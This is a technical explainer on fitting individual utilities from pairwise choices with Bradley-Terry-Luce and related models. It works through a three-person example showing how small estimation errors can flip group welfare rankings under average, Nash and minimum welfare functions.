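# Estimating individual utilities from pairwise comparisons, and how estimation error affects welfare judgements

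## From one person's choices to a judgement about a group

Pairwise comparison measures a person's preferences by showing them two options at a time and asking which they like better. Given enough answers, a statistical model can estimate a set of numbers, one for each option, that fits the person's pattern of choices. Decision theorists call each number a *utility*, a measure of how desirable the option is to that person. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a scientific basis in 1927, and researchers have since applied it to political attitudes, consumer products and works of art.

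Individual utilities are often estimated in order to judge which option is best for a group. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses the utilities of 18 people connected with a US food charity (donors, volunteers, dispatchers and recipient organisations). An earlier project had fitted those utilities from pairwise comparisons, to help decide which of several hundred organisations should receive a donation. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for heart transplantation. It elicits each stakeholder's weights on the features of an outcome, scales every set of weights to the same length, and averages them into a single utility function for the community. In both cases, the judgement about the group depends on the accuracy of the individual utilities.

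### What a utility tells you

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. What else you can learn from the numbers depends on the information used to assign them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. That order is *ordinal* information, and any three numbers that rise from Amsterdam to Cardiff represent it, such as 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100. *Cardinal* information includes the relative sizes of the differences, for example whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam.

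The classical way to measure differences in utility is to offer a lottery. Suppose you are indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both sets of numbers are correct because we can choose the zero point and the unit freely, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different ones for temperature.

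A rule that adds or averages utilities needs cardinal information, because ordinal numbers represent only the order of the options, and their averages depend on which numbers are used. For example, one gamble might give an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4, and another an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Relabelling the top option 10 instead of 5 keeps the person's order the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble ranks higher.

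Even cardinal utilities don't let us compare one person's utility with another's. Two travellers can give identical answers to every question, including those about lotteries, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

### Three people, three options

A small example will serve from here on. Three people have the following utilities for options A, B and C.

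| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

For now, we assume that these are the true utilities and that they share a common scale, so a 4 for person 1 means as much as a 4 for person 3. No real study starts with true utilities on a common scale.

Each row of the table is one person's *utility vector*, which lists that person's utilities for all the options. Person 1's is (4, 2.5, 1). Each column is a *utility profile*, which lists everyone's utilities for one option. Option A's is (4, 4, 1). Pardeshi and colleagues instead use "utility vector" for the column, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses "profile" for the whole table.

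The distinction between rows and columns matters because utilities are estimated one row at a time, from each person's answers about their own preferences, while a judgement about the group uses the columns. An option's profile therefore combines estimates from several separate fits, and one of them may be much less reliable than the others.

The table also shows that a ranking leaves out how much each option is worth to a person. Persons 1 and 2 both rank A over B over C, but C is worth twice as much to person 2 as to person 1. Person 3 ranks the options in the reverse order.

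### From a profile to a single number

A *welfare function* turns a utility profile into one number for the group. People disagree about which function is right, and different functions can rank the same actions differently. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of two actions with profiles (3, 0) and (1, 1). The first action is better by total utility, but the second is better by the utility of the worst-off person.

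Both criteria belong to one family, the weighted power mean. For a profile u = (u₁, …, uₙ) of positive utilities, and weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to one, it is

M(u; w, p) = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)  for p ≠ 0

M(u; w, 0) = u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ  for p = 0.

The formula raises each utility to the power p, takes the weighted average, and then raises the result to the power 1/p. The weights set how much each person counts, and each is 1/n if everyone counts equally. The number p sets how much emphasis the formula puts on the badly off. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, which ranks options as the utilitarian sum does. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, or *Nash welfare*, which with equal weights ranks options by the product of the utilities. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the *minimum*, the utility of the worst-off person, and the influence of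 the weights disappears. With equal weights, the example gives the following results.

| Welfare function | p | Option A | Option B | Option C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.33 | A |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 2.52 (product 16) | 2.5 (product 15.6) | 2 (product 8) | A, barely |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | B |

The ranking of options A and B reverses at a p of about −0.04, just below Nash welfare, because person 3 does badly under A. The gains of persons 1 and 2 make up for this under the average but not under the minimum.

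*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that power means are the only welfare functions that satisfy seven conditions. Welfare should rise when someone's utility rises and nobody's falls. It should not depend on which person has which utility. Small changes in utility should not make the ranking jump. People who are equally well off under two options should not influence the choice between them, and multiplying everybody's utility by the same factor should not change the ranking. These five conditions force welfare to be a sum of powers or logarithms of the utilities, up to a transformation that preserves the ranking. The other two fix the scale by requiring that doubling every utility doubles welfare and that a group in which everyone has utility 1 has welfare 1.

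A further requirement, the Pigou-Dalton principle, concerns fairness. If the average stays put and everyone's utility moves closer to it, welfare should not fall. This rules out any p above 1. The far end of the excluded range is the maximum, the utility of the best-off person. *Optimal Voting* (2026), which applies the power mean to elections, calls that case "Maximax", says that it largely represents unfairness, and includes it mainly because it is a special case of the family. (Pardeshi and colleagues label it egalitarian, presumably by a slip.)

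Fairness in this sense still allows any p of 1 or less. The best-known argument for the sum is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises. Suppose that each person's preferences over risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences obey them too and treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities, apart from a choice of zero and unit.

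Critics of the sum usually object that it ignores distribution. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a sum rates a world where half the people have welfare 1 and the other half 0 as highly as a world where everyone has 0.5. Nash welfare ranks the second world higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as favouring broad approval over polarising outcomes that benefit one group at another's expense. But a single person at zero makes both Nash welfare and the minimum zero, however well off everyone else is. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2026) finds the minimum overly conservative. The example supports this, because the minimum scores A and C equally although A is worth far more to persons 1 and 2.

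The choice of p is an ethical one and statistics will not settle it. It does, however, decide which errors in the utilities matter.

### Why people compare instead of giving numbers

A welfare function that needs numbers could use people's own ratings, but people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting each scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on several qualities and, after a two-day break, compared the same paintings in pairs. Average scores ranged from 2.30 for one specialist to 3.65 for another, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of that spread may reflect differences between the paintings, since the specialists worked in three panels on different kinds of painting. But differences this large, among specialists who had all studied reference paintings illustrating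 the scale, suggest that a 3 did not mean the same thing to all of them.

Comparisons avoid this problem because nobody has to decide what a score of 3 means. In the same experiment, the experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 (1 is perfect agreement).

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports a broader test with online workers on seven tasks, including judging the areas of circles, guessing ages from photographs and rating advertising tag-lines. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to choose between two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes or, for the two tasks without a right answer, disagreements. Direct comparison did better in six of the seven tasks. Its advantage was large for circles (6% errors against 17%) and slight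 for spotting spelling mistakes (40% against 42%), but it did slightly worse for tag-lines (44% disagreements against 42%). The paper's explanation for the general advantage is that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting, so asking for scores first adds noise. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks, taking 98 seconds against 181 for the circles. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found the same advantages in speed and consistency, but with only eight participants.

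Comparisons still take a lot of time to collect, because a score places one item, whereas a comparison only relates two, and many are needed to place them all. Zhao and colleagues collected 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 scores, and the comparisons took about 108 of the experts' 115 hours. The comparisons gave a good ranking, but in arbitrary units, so the team used the scores to set the scale.

The more basic objection is that a single comparison doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Persons 1 and 2 in the example both choose A over C, but their choices don't show that the gap in utility is 3 for one and 2 for the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) therefore argues for asking people what they would be willing to pay, though it concedes that annotators often find it unclear how to put a number on quality. The alternative is to infer the strength of a preference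 from how consistently someone chooses. People waver between options they value about equally and seldom waver when the gap is wide, so the frequency of each choice gives information about the size of the gap. Choice models such as Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) estimate utilities from those frequencies.

### Fitted numbers in place of true ones

Welfare theory mostly takes the table of utilities as given. Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, observe that most work on dividing goods fairly assumes exact numerical values, even though reporting such values is mentally demanding and error-prone. One of their procedures uses the BTL model to fit values from comparisons, then allocates items based on the fitted values. Pardeshi and colleagues use past decisions to learn which welfare function a policy maker follows, and they also treat the utilities as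 known. They acknowledge that the food charity's utilities are not completely accurate, and leave the case of estimated utilities to future work.

In the running example, an error of three per cent in one person's utility for one option is enough to reverse the group's choice. If the fitted value of person 3's utility for A is 0.97 when the true value is 1, the product for A drops from 16 to 15.5, and Nash welfare ranks B first.

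Fitted utilities can go wrong in four ways. First, when a person has given too few answers, chance strongly affects the fit, and this sampling error shrinks only as more answers come in. Second, methods that need few answers borrow information from other people, which may make someone with unusual tastes look too much like everyone else. The pipeline in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, describes each newcomer as a mixture of patterns found in earlier respondents. Third, the choice model may be wrong about how people answer, in which case more answers make the estimate steadier but don't correct it. Fourth, the fits of different people have no common scale, because person 1's answers about their own preferences can't show how their zero point and unit compare with person 3's.

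## Choice models that turn answers into scores

A choice model gives each option a score and links the scores to the probability of each choice. If person 3 in the running example picks B over A 82 times out of 100, the model converts that frequency into a gap between two scores. The BTL model is the standard one for pairwise comparisons. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from a condition on how people choose from larger and smaller sets. The formula can also be derived by assuming that a person has fixed utilities but perceives them with random noise.

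### Luce's choice axiom

Write P(a | S) for the probability that a person picks option a when offered the set S. Luce's axiom concerns a set T and any smaller set S inside it. For every option a in S, it requires that

P(a | T) = P(a | S) × P(S | T),

where P(S | T) is the probability that the person's choice from T is one of the options in S. Picking a from the whole set is then exactly as likely as first narrowing the choice to S and then picking a from S. Luce accepted that the route might matter in complex decisions, where people sort options into categories before choosing. For simple decisions he argued that it should not.

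*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) sets out an equivalent form of the axiom, in which the odds of choosing a over b stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose person 3, offered all three options, picks C 78.6% of the time, B 17.5% and A 3.9%. The odds of B against A are about 4.5 to 1. If we take C away, those odds must stay the same, so person 3 picks B 82% of the time.

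To get scores from the axiom, we also need *positivity*, the condition that each option in any pair has some chance of winning. The derivation then takes four steps.

1. Let T be the set of all the options, and give each option the score v(a) = P(a | T). Positivity and the axiom together guarantee that every score is above zero.
2. Let S contain just a and b. The probability that the choice from T falls in S is v(a) + v(b), so the axiom becomes v(a) = P(a over b) × (v(a) + v(b)).
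3. Divide both sides by v(a) + v(b). This gives the BTL formula:

   P(a over b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

4. Multiply every score by the same positive number. The number cancels, so the new scores fit equally well. No other change is possible, because the formula makes v(a)/v(b) equal to the odds of a over b, and the person's choice probabilities fix those odds.

The numbers v are the *Luce scores*. Person 3's scores are 0.039 for A, 0.175 for B and 0.786 for C. Dividing them all by A's score gives 1, 4.48 and 20.1, which predict the same choices.

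Positivity matters because the BTL model can measure the strength of a preference only if people sometimes choose the option they usually reject. If person 3 never chose A over C, their choices would show which one they preferred but put no limit on the size of the gap. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, without positivity, Luce's choice axiom allows a person to discard every option that is not best according to some fixed ranking, then choose at random, with Luce's probabilities, among those that tie for best. That person's scores describe only how they break ties.

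### A test with three options

Luce's axiom compares choices from sets of different sizes, and a study that offers only pairs has nothing to compare. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that the axiom is then vacuous: no set of pairwise answers could violate it. The BTL formula does restrict pairwise answers, however, through the *product rule*. For any three options a, b and c,

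P(a over b) × P(b over c) × P(c over a) = P(b over a) × P(c over b) × P(a over c).

The BTL model allows a person's answers to form a cycle, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. However, it requires the reverse cycle, in which the person prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, to be equally likely.

The product rule also lets us recover the scores from pairwise comparisons alone. We can set A's score to 1, B's score to the odds of B over A, and C's score to the odds of C over A. By the product rule, the odds of C over B then equal C's score divided by B's, so the BTL formula holds for all three pairs.

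This gives a testable prediction. If person 3 picks B over A 82% of the time and C over B 82% of the time, the odds are 4.48 to 1 in both cases. The odds of C over A should therefore be 4.48 × 4.48, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. Both sides of the product rule then equal 0.032. Suppose instead that person 3 picked C over A only 82% of the time. The product would be 0.122 in one direction around the circle and 0.027 in the other, so no set of scores could reproduce all three frequencies.

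With a finite number of answers the two sides will never match exactly, so a test has to check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that the model has testable implications only if some of the questions form a cycle. If a person compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C, their answers can't contradict the model. The scores will fit perfectly, but that is no evidence that the model is right.

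### Logit scores

Luce scores multiply, which makes them awkward to work with. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences. If θ(a) = log v(a), the BTL formula becomes

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(a) − θ(b))).

The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of the difference between the two *logit scores* θ. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The probability never reaches 100%, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. Bradley and Terry noted in 1952 that the logarithms lie on a linear scale. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, Zermelo's paper lacks this insight.

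Person 3's Luce scores of 1, 4.48 and 20.1 have logarithms of 0, 1.5 and 3. The logarithms have the same spacing as person 3's true utilities of 1, 2.5 and 4, because the frequencies in the example come from those utilities. In a real study we would see only the choices, not the true utilities.

### Utility plus noise

The formula can also be derived from utility, which Luce's derivation does not mention. This approach goes back to Thurstone's 1927 paper. Thurstone supposed that each option has a fixed value for a person, but that the impression it makes varies from one moment to the next. When comparing two options, the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. This would explain why people waver most between options they value about equally.

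Economists call this a *random utility model*. The impression of option a is θ(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is random noise, drawn afresh and independently for each option. The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the noise. The BTL formula follows if the noise has a *Gumbel distribution*, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability of a value below x is then exp(−e^−x).

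Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof. We can write Gumbel noise as ε = −log Y, where Y is an exponential random variable with mean 1, like the waiting time for an event that happens once a minute on average. The person picks a over b when

θ(a) − log Y(a) > θ(b) − log Y(b).

Taking exponentials of both sides, and writing v for e^θ, turns this into v(a)/Y(a) > v(b)/Y(b), or equivalently Y(a)/v(a) < Y(b)/v(b). Dividing a waiting time by v speeds the process up by a factor of v. So the person picks a if an event that happens v(a) times a minute, on average, occurs before another that happens v(b) times a minute. The probability of that is the first rate's share of the total:

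∫₀^∞ v(a) e^(−v(a)t) e^(−v(b)t) dt = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

There is a reason one might expect Gumbel noise, apart from its convenience. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh, which assumes that a person's impression of an option results from many small stimuli. The noise will be close to normal if the impression is the average of these stimuli, but for many kinds of stimulus it will be close to Gumbel if the impression is the strongest of them.

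Yellott's reason for using Gumbel noise concerns duplicate options. If someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, their chance of taking coffee should presumably stay the same when they are instead offered ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. Yellott proves that, among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. Unlike the highest of ten normal draws, the highest of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted upwards by a fixed amount, so all three drinks gain equally.

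### How far Thurstone's model differs

Thurstone assumed normal noise, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data very similarly, and Yellott notes that Luce's 1959 book included a table in which their predictions for pairs were virtually identical.

In the running example, person 3 picks B over A, and C over B, 82% of the time. The BTL model predicts that they will pick C over A 95.3% of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 96.5%. Even if we knew the other two probabilities exactly, we would have to ask person 3 to choose between A and C roughly a thousand times to tell these predictions apart with any confidence. The models differ more, in relative terms, for lopsided choices. If person 3 instead picked B over A, and C over B, 90% of the time, the BTL model would give A a 1.2% chance of beating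 C, while Thurstone's would give it 0.5%. The two models' scores are also in different units, so they should not be mixed.

A model that assumes a different psychological process gives similar answers. Yellott discusses one that Dawkins proposed in 1969, in which each option has a threshold and a person can choose it only when a fluctuating level of excitation rises above that threshold. From the same two frequencies, this model predicts that people choose C over A 93.3% of the time. Dawkins collected a great deal of pairwise data, and all three models fitted it very well.

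Pairwise choices therefore reveal little about the process that produces them. Yellott shows that this remains true even with unlimited data, because Gumbel noise is not the only kind that leads to the BTL formula for pairs. The alternatives, however, are too contrived for practical use. To identify the Gumbel distribution, a researcher also needs to know how people choose from sets of three. This ambiguity usually matters little for the utilities, because normal and Gumbel noise give scores with nearly the same relative spacing unless the choices are very one-sided.

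### The offset and the unit

Even if we knew someone's choice probabilities exactly, two things about their utilities would remain undetermined. One is the *offset*. The BTL formula uses only differences between logit scores, so we can add the same constant to all of a person's scores without changing any prediction. (In Luce scores, this is the free multiplier from step 4.) Noise that affects all the options equally, such as a good mood, cancels in the same way.

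The other is the unit. Let u(a) be the person's utility for a, and let λ be their *choice consistency*, which is high when their choices involve little noise. The impression of option a is then u(a) + ε(a)/λ. Multiplying every impression by λ does not change which is largest, so the person chooses as if the utilities were λu(a) and the noise had its standard size. This means that

θ(a) − θ(b) = λ × (u(a) − u(b)).

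The data determine the product on the right but not its two factors, so the logit scale in effect measures differences in utility in units of the person's own noise. A fitted gap of 1.5 could reflect a large difference in utility and a careless respondent, or a small difference and a careful one.

Here are four descriptions of person 3. The first has the true utilities, with a choice consistency of 1.

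| Utilities for A, B, C | Choice consistency λ | B over A | C over B | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2.5, 4 | 1 | 82% | 82% | 95% |
| 0, 1.5, 3 | 1 | 82% | 82% | 95% |
| 2, 5, 8 | 0.5 | 82% | 82% | 95% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Asking person 3 more questions about A, B and C would not help us choose between these rows. In all of them, B lies exactly halfway between A and C. The choices determine the relative sizes of the differences between person 3's utilities, which is the cardinal information a lottery would also provide, but not the zero point or the unit, which we would need to compare person 3 with anyone else. In the second row, for example, person 3's utility for A is 0, which would reduce option A's Nash welfare from 2.52 to 0.

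Analysts set the zero point and scale of the scores by convention. They might set one option's score to zero or make the scores average zero, and they usually set λ to 1. In the course note *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire warns students that the scale parameter still exists even though the data cannot identify it. Two people can therefore differ in how consistently they choose even when analysts set λ to 1 for both.

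Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate a person's utility function for money and the size of the noise together. They can do so because they fix the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1. The last row of the table does the same for person 3, which gives a λ of 3. This usefully expresses noise as a fraction of the distance between the person's best and worst outcomes. But it doesn't solve the problem, because the unit is chosen rather than estimated, and someone who cares intensely about the outcome gets the same range as someone who hardly cares.

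### From predicting choices to measuring utility

A model can predict choices well even if its scores aren't utilities. The BTL formula also predicts the results of chess games, where the scores represent playing strength. Hamilton and colleagues derive the formula without referring to a chooser, by finding the probabilities that reproduce each option's number of wins with as few other assumptions as possible.

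Treating logit scores as utilities requires assuming that the person has a stable utility for each option and that noise of the same spread is added to each utility. Chen and Liu make this assumption explicitly, attributing the noise to factors such as limited attention, changes of mood and misread questions.

The model has some support because people do change their answers. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people who face the same choice between risky prospects twice make the same decision about 75–85% of the time. Person 3, with a choice consistency of 1, would repeat about 77% of their answers across the three pairs, so the amount of noise in the example is realistic. The repeated-choice evidence shows that choices are noisy, but not that the noise depends on utility differences in the way the model requires.

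Theories of how people decide provide more direct support. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm mention two that lead to the same choice probabilities. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a person accumulates noisy evidence for and against each option until it reaches a threshold. The logit gap then reflects how fast the evidence builds up, so it measures utility only if that speed is proportional to the strength of the preference. In the theory of *rational inattention*, a person does not know at first how good the options are and decides how much effort to put into finding out. Utility enters directly here, because the person weighs the benefits of a better choice against that effort.

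Rational inattention also shows how the scores can mislead. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain that, in this theory, an option's score is its utility divided by the cost of information, plus a term for the person's prior beliefs about it. If person 3 had heard good things about B, B's score would overstate its utility. The choices would still satisfy the product rule, so the test with three options would not detect the problem.

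It is also unclear whether utility corresponds to the logit score or the Luce score. Hamilton and colleagues derive the BTL formula another way, by giving the impression of each option an exponential distribution whose mean is its Luce score, v. The noise is then larger for better options instead of the same for all, and the natural measure of an option's value is v. Person 3's utilities would be 1, 4.48 and 20.1, which puts B only 18% of the way from A to C. With Gumbel noise added to logit scores, B is halfway. Both accounts predict the same answer probabilities whenever person 3 compares two of the three options.

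We could test whether the logit scores or the Luce scores are the utilities by offering person 3 a choice between B for certain and a gamble between C and A. Assuming person 3 maximises expected utility, they should be indifferent at a 50% chance of C if the logit scores are the utilities, and at an 18% chance if the Luce scores are.

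## Fitting one person's utilities

A researcher sees only a limited number of a person's answers, not their choice probabilities. Suppose we ask person 3 about each pair 20 times, and they prefer B to A 16 times, C to B 16 times and C to A 19 times. By the product rule, the odds of C over A should be 16 to 1, but the observed odds are 19 to 1, so no set of scores reproduces these frequencies exactly. We therefore need a rule for choosing the scores that fit best. The usual one is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the scores that make the person's actual answers most probable.

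### The likelihood

Write w(a, b) for the number of times the person chose a over b. If the answers are independent, so that person 3 isn't simply repeating earlier answers from memory, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Its logarithm, the *log-likelihood*, is a sum over all ordered pairs of options, where the BTL formula gives each probability:

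ℓ(θ) = Σ w(a, b) × log P(a over b).

To see the shape of this function, take a single pair with n questions, of which a won w. Let δ be the gap θ(a) − θ(b), and P the probability that a wins. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, gives the derivatives of the pair's contribution with respect to δ:

first derivative: w − nP

second derivative: −nP(1 − P).

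The second derivative is always negative, so each pair's contribution is a concave function of the gap. Gaps are differences between scores, and a sum of concave functions is concave, so the whole log-likelihood is concave in the logit scores. It has no false peaks, and any point where it is level is the best fit. (It is not concave in the Luce scores, which is why proofs usually switch to logits.)

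We fix the offset by making the scores average zero. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves that there is then at most one best fit, provided the *comparison graph*, which links each pair of options we asked about, is connected. If the graph were in two separate parts, we could not tell from the answers how the scores in one part compare with those in the other.

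At the peak, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Adding up the first derivatives for all the pairs that include a gives the fitting condition

W(a) = Σ n(a, b) × P(a over b),

where the sum runs over the other options b, W(a) is the total number of comparisons that a won, and n(a, b) is the number of times we asked about a and b. The left side is the observed number of wins and the right side is the number the model expects. Maximum likelihood makes the two equal for every option.

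In person 3's answers, A wins 5 comparisons, B wins 20 and C wins 35. These totals are symmetric around B, so the centred scores have the form (−d, 0, d), and the condition for C is

20 / (1 + e^−d) + 20 / (1 + e^−2d) = 35.

The solution is d = 1.42, so the fitted scores are (−1.42, 0, 1.42), against true values of (−1.5, 0, 1.5). Under the fitted scores, C should beat B 16.1 times and A 18.9 times on average, which matches C's total wins but not the result for each pair. Person 3's answers are only about 3% less probable under the true scores than under the fitted ones.

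The fit uses only the win totals. If person 3 had preferred B to A 15 times, C to B 15 times and C to A all 20 times, the totals would still be 5, 20 and 35, so the scores would be the same. The results for individual pairs help us judge whether the model is right, but they affect the scores only through the totals. This dependence on totals alone is a special property of the BTL model. Wang, Pan and Yan (2025) point out in *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* that we could also fit Thurstone's model by matching win totals, but the result would differ from maximum likelihood.

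### A recipe for finding the scores

With more options, we need a general method for solving the fitting conditions. Zermelo's method starts by rewriting them in Luce scores:

v(a) = W(a) / Σ [n(a, b) / (v(a) + v(b))].

Since v(a) appears on both sides, we can't read off the answer, but we can approach it by repetition.

1. Give every option a score of 1.
2. Put the current scores into the right-hand side to get a new score for each option.
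3. Rescale the new scores, for example by dividing them all by B's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

In the first pass for person 3, C's new score is 35 / (20/2 + 20/2) = 1.75, while A gets 0.25 and B gets 1. After rescaling, the second pass gives 0.22 for A, 1 for B and 2.36 for C. C reaches 3.96 after nine passes, and the scores settle at 0.24, 1 and 4.13, whose logarithms are −1.42, 0 and 1.42.

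Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a version of this procedure converges to the maximum likelihood fit whenever a finite one exists. Hunter explains why no pass can make the fit worse. The term −log(v(a) + v(b)) makes the log-likelihood hard to maximize directly, so each pass replaces it with a straight line that touches it at the current scores and lies below it everywhere else. The simplified function is easy to maximize, and moving to its maximum also raises the true log-likelihood, unless the scores are already the best ones.

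The recipe is reliable but slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same fitting condition differently:

v(a) = Σ [w(a, b) v(b) / (v(a) + v(b))] / Σ [w(b, a) / (v(a) + v(b))].

On artificial data with 1,000 options and 50,000 comparisons, this version needed 12 passes on average and Zermelo's needed 1,270. On five real data sets, it was 3 to 41 times faster. For person 3, it gives C a score 4.14 times B's after three passes.

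Newman updates the options one at a time, using each new score as soon as it is available. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that the method's speed depends on this, and that updating all the scores at once may never converge. This can happen with just two options. If B beats A 16 times out of 20, Newman's formula sets B's score to four times A's and A's to a quarter of B's. Starting from 1 and 1, simultaneous updates give A 0.25 and B 4, then return both to 1, and repeat this cycle forever. Updating A first and then B gives the correct ratio of 4 immediately.

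Hunter notes that standard logistic regression can also fit the model, and according to Newman the classical Newton's method is usually fastest when there are few options. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews *spectral* methods, which use a random walk that tends to move from losing options to winning ones. The share of time the walk spends at each option estimates its Luce score. For person 3, this gives 0.23, 1 and 4.08, close to the maximum likelihood fit, and an iterative version converges to that fit. Speed hardly matters with one person and a handful of options. A more serious problem is that the best fit may not be finite.

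### Ford's condition

Ford also found that a finite solution exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other.

To see why, suppose that a group G wins every comparison with the other options, and add up the fitting conditions for the options in G. Each comparison within G has exactly one winner, so it adds one to both the observed and the expected total and cancels out. This leaves the comparisons between G and the other options. G's observed wins equal the number of these comparisons, while its expected wins are the sum of their predicted probabilities. With finite scores every probability is below 1, so the expected wins can't equal the observed wins. Hunter gives another argument, which goes back to Ford. Doubling the Luce score of every option in G always makes the answers more probable, so no finite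 set of scores is the best.

Person 3's 60 answers satisfy the condition, because A sometimes beats B, B sometimes beats C, and C beats A. Even if C had beaten A all 20 times, the wins of A over B and of B over C would have kept the scores finite.

The failure can also be partial. If person 3 never chose A but sometimes chose B over C and sometimes C over B, the gap between B and C would be finite and only A's score would go to minus infinity. An earlier technical report co-written by Whelan describes an efficient way to find which ratios of scores remain finite.

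Analysts who only want a ranking often drop the options whose scores are hard to estimate. Hunter removed four racing drivers who had come last in every race they entered, and Newman removed three monkeys from a study of dominance. This is risky when the scores represent utilities, because the options a person always or never chooses are their best and worst, and a welfare function such as the minimum depends heavily on the worst.

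### When consistent answers give infinite estimates

If we ask person 3 about each pair only once, there are eight possible sets of answers. Six correspond to a ranking of the options and give infinite estimates, because the top option wins both of its comparisons. The other two are cycles, in which every option wins once, and they give equal estimates for all three options. So no set of answers would produce estimates near (−1.5, 0, 1.5).

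Asking more questions makes the problem less likely. The chance that at least one estimate is infinite, given person 3's true utilities and a choice consistency of 1, is as follows.

| Questions per pair | Total questions | Chance of an infinite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 15 | 47% |
| 10 | 30 | 15% |
| 20 | 60 | 1.3% |

A person's utilities are harder to estimate if they choose more consistently, because they seldom pick the option they usually reject. If person 3's choice consistency were 2 instead of 1, the chance of an infinite estimate after 60 questions would be 58%. The chance never falls to zero, which is one reason Hunter advises interpreting the standard errors of these estimates cautiously.

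If a person's answers are perfectly consistent, we can infer how they rank the options but not how far apart their utilities are, because widening any gaps we propose would improve the fit.

Software can hide this. If we apply Zermelo's recipe to three consistent answers, C's score is 2 times B's after the first pass, 3.2 times after the second and 4.5 times after the third, and the ratio keeps rising without limit. A program that stops after a set number of passes will report a finite gap whose size depends on when it stopped. Newman's version makes the failure obvious because it gives an option that wins every comparison an infinite score in one step.

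### Penalties and priors

The usual remedy is to add a reason to prefer moderate scores. A *ridge penalty* subtracts a multiple of the squared scores from the log-likelihood, so that we maximise

ℓ(θ) − (κ/2) × Σ θ(a)².

The number κ sets the strength of the penalty. Widening the gaps can raise the log-likelihood only so far, since it can't exceed zero, while the penalty grows without limit. The best scores are therefore always finite. The fitting condition becomes

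W(a) − expected wins of a = κ × θ(a),

so an option with a positive score now wins more often than the model expects. In other words, the penalty pulls its score towards zero.

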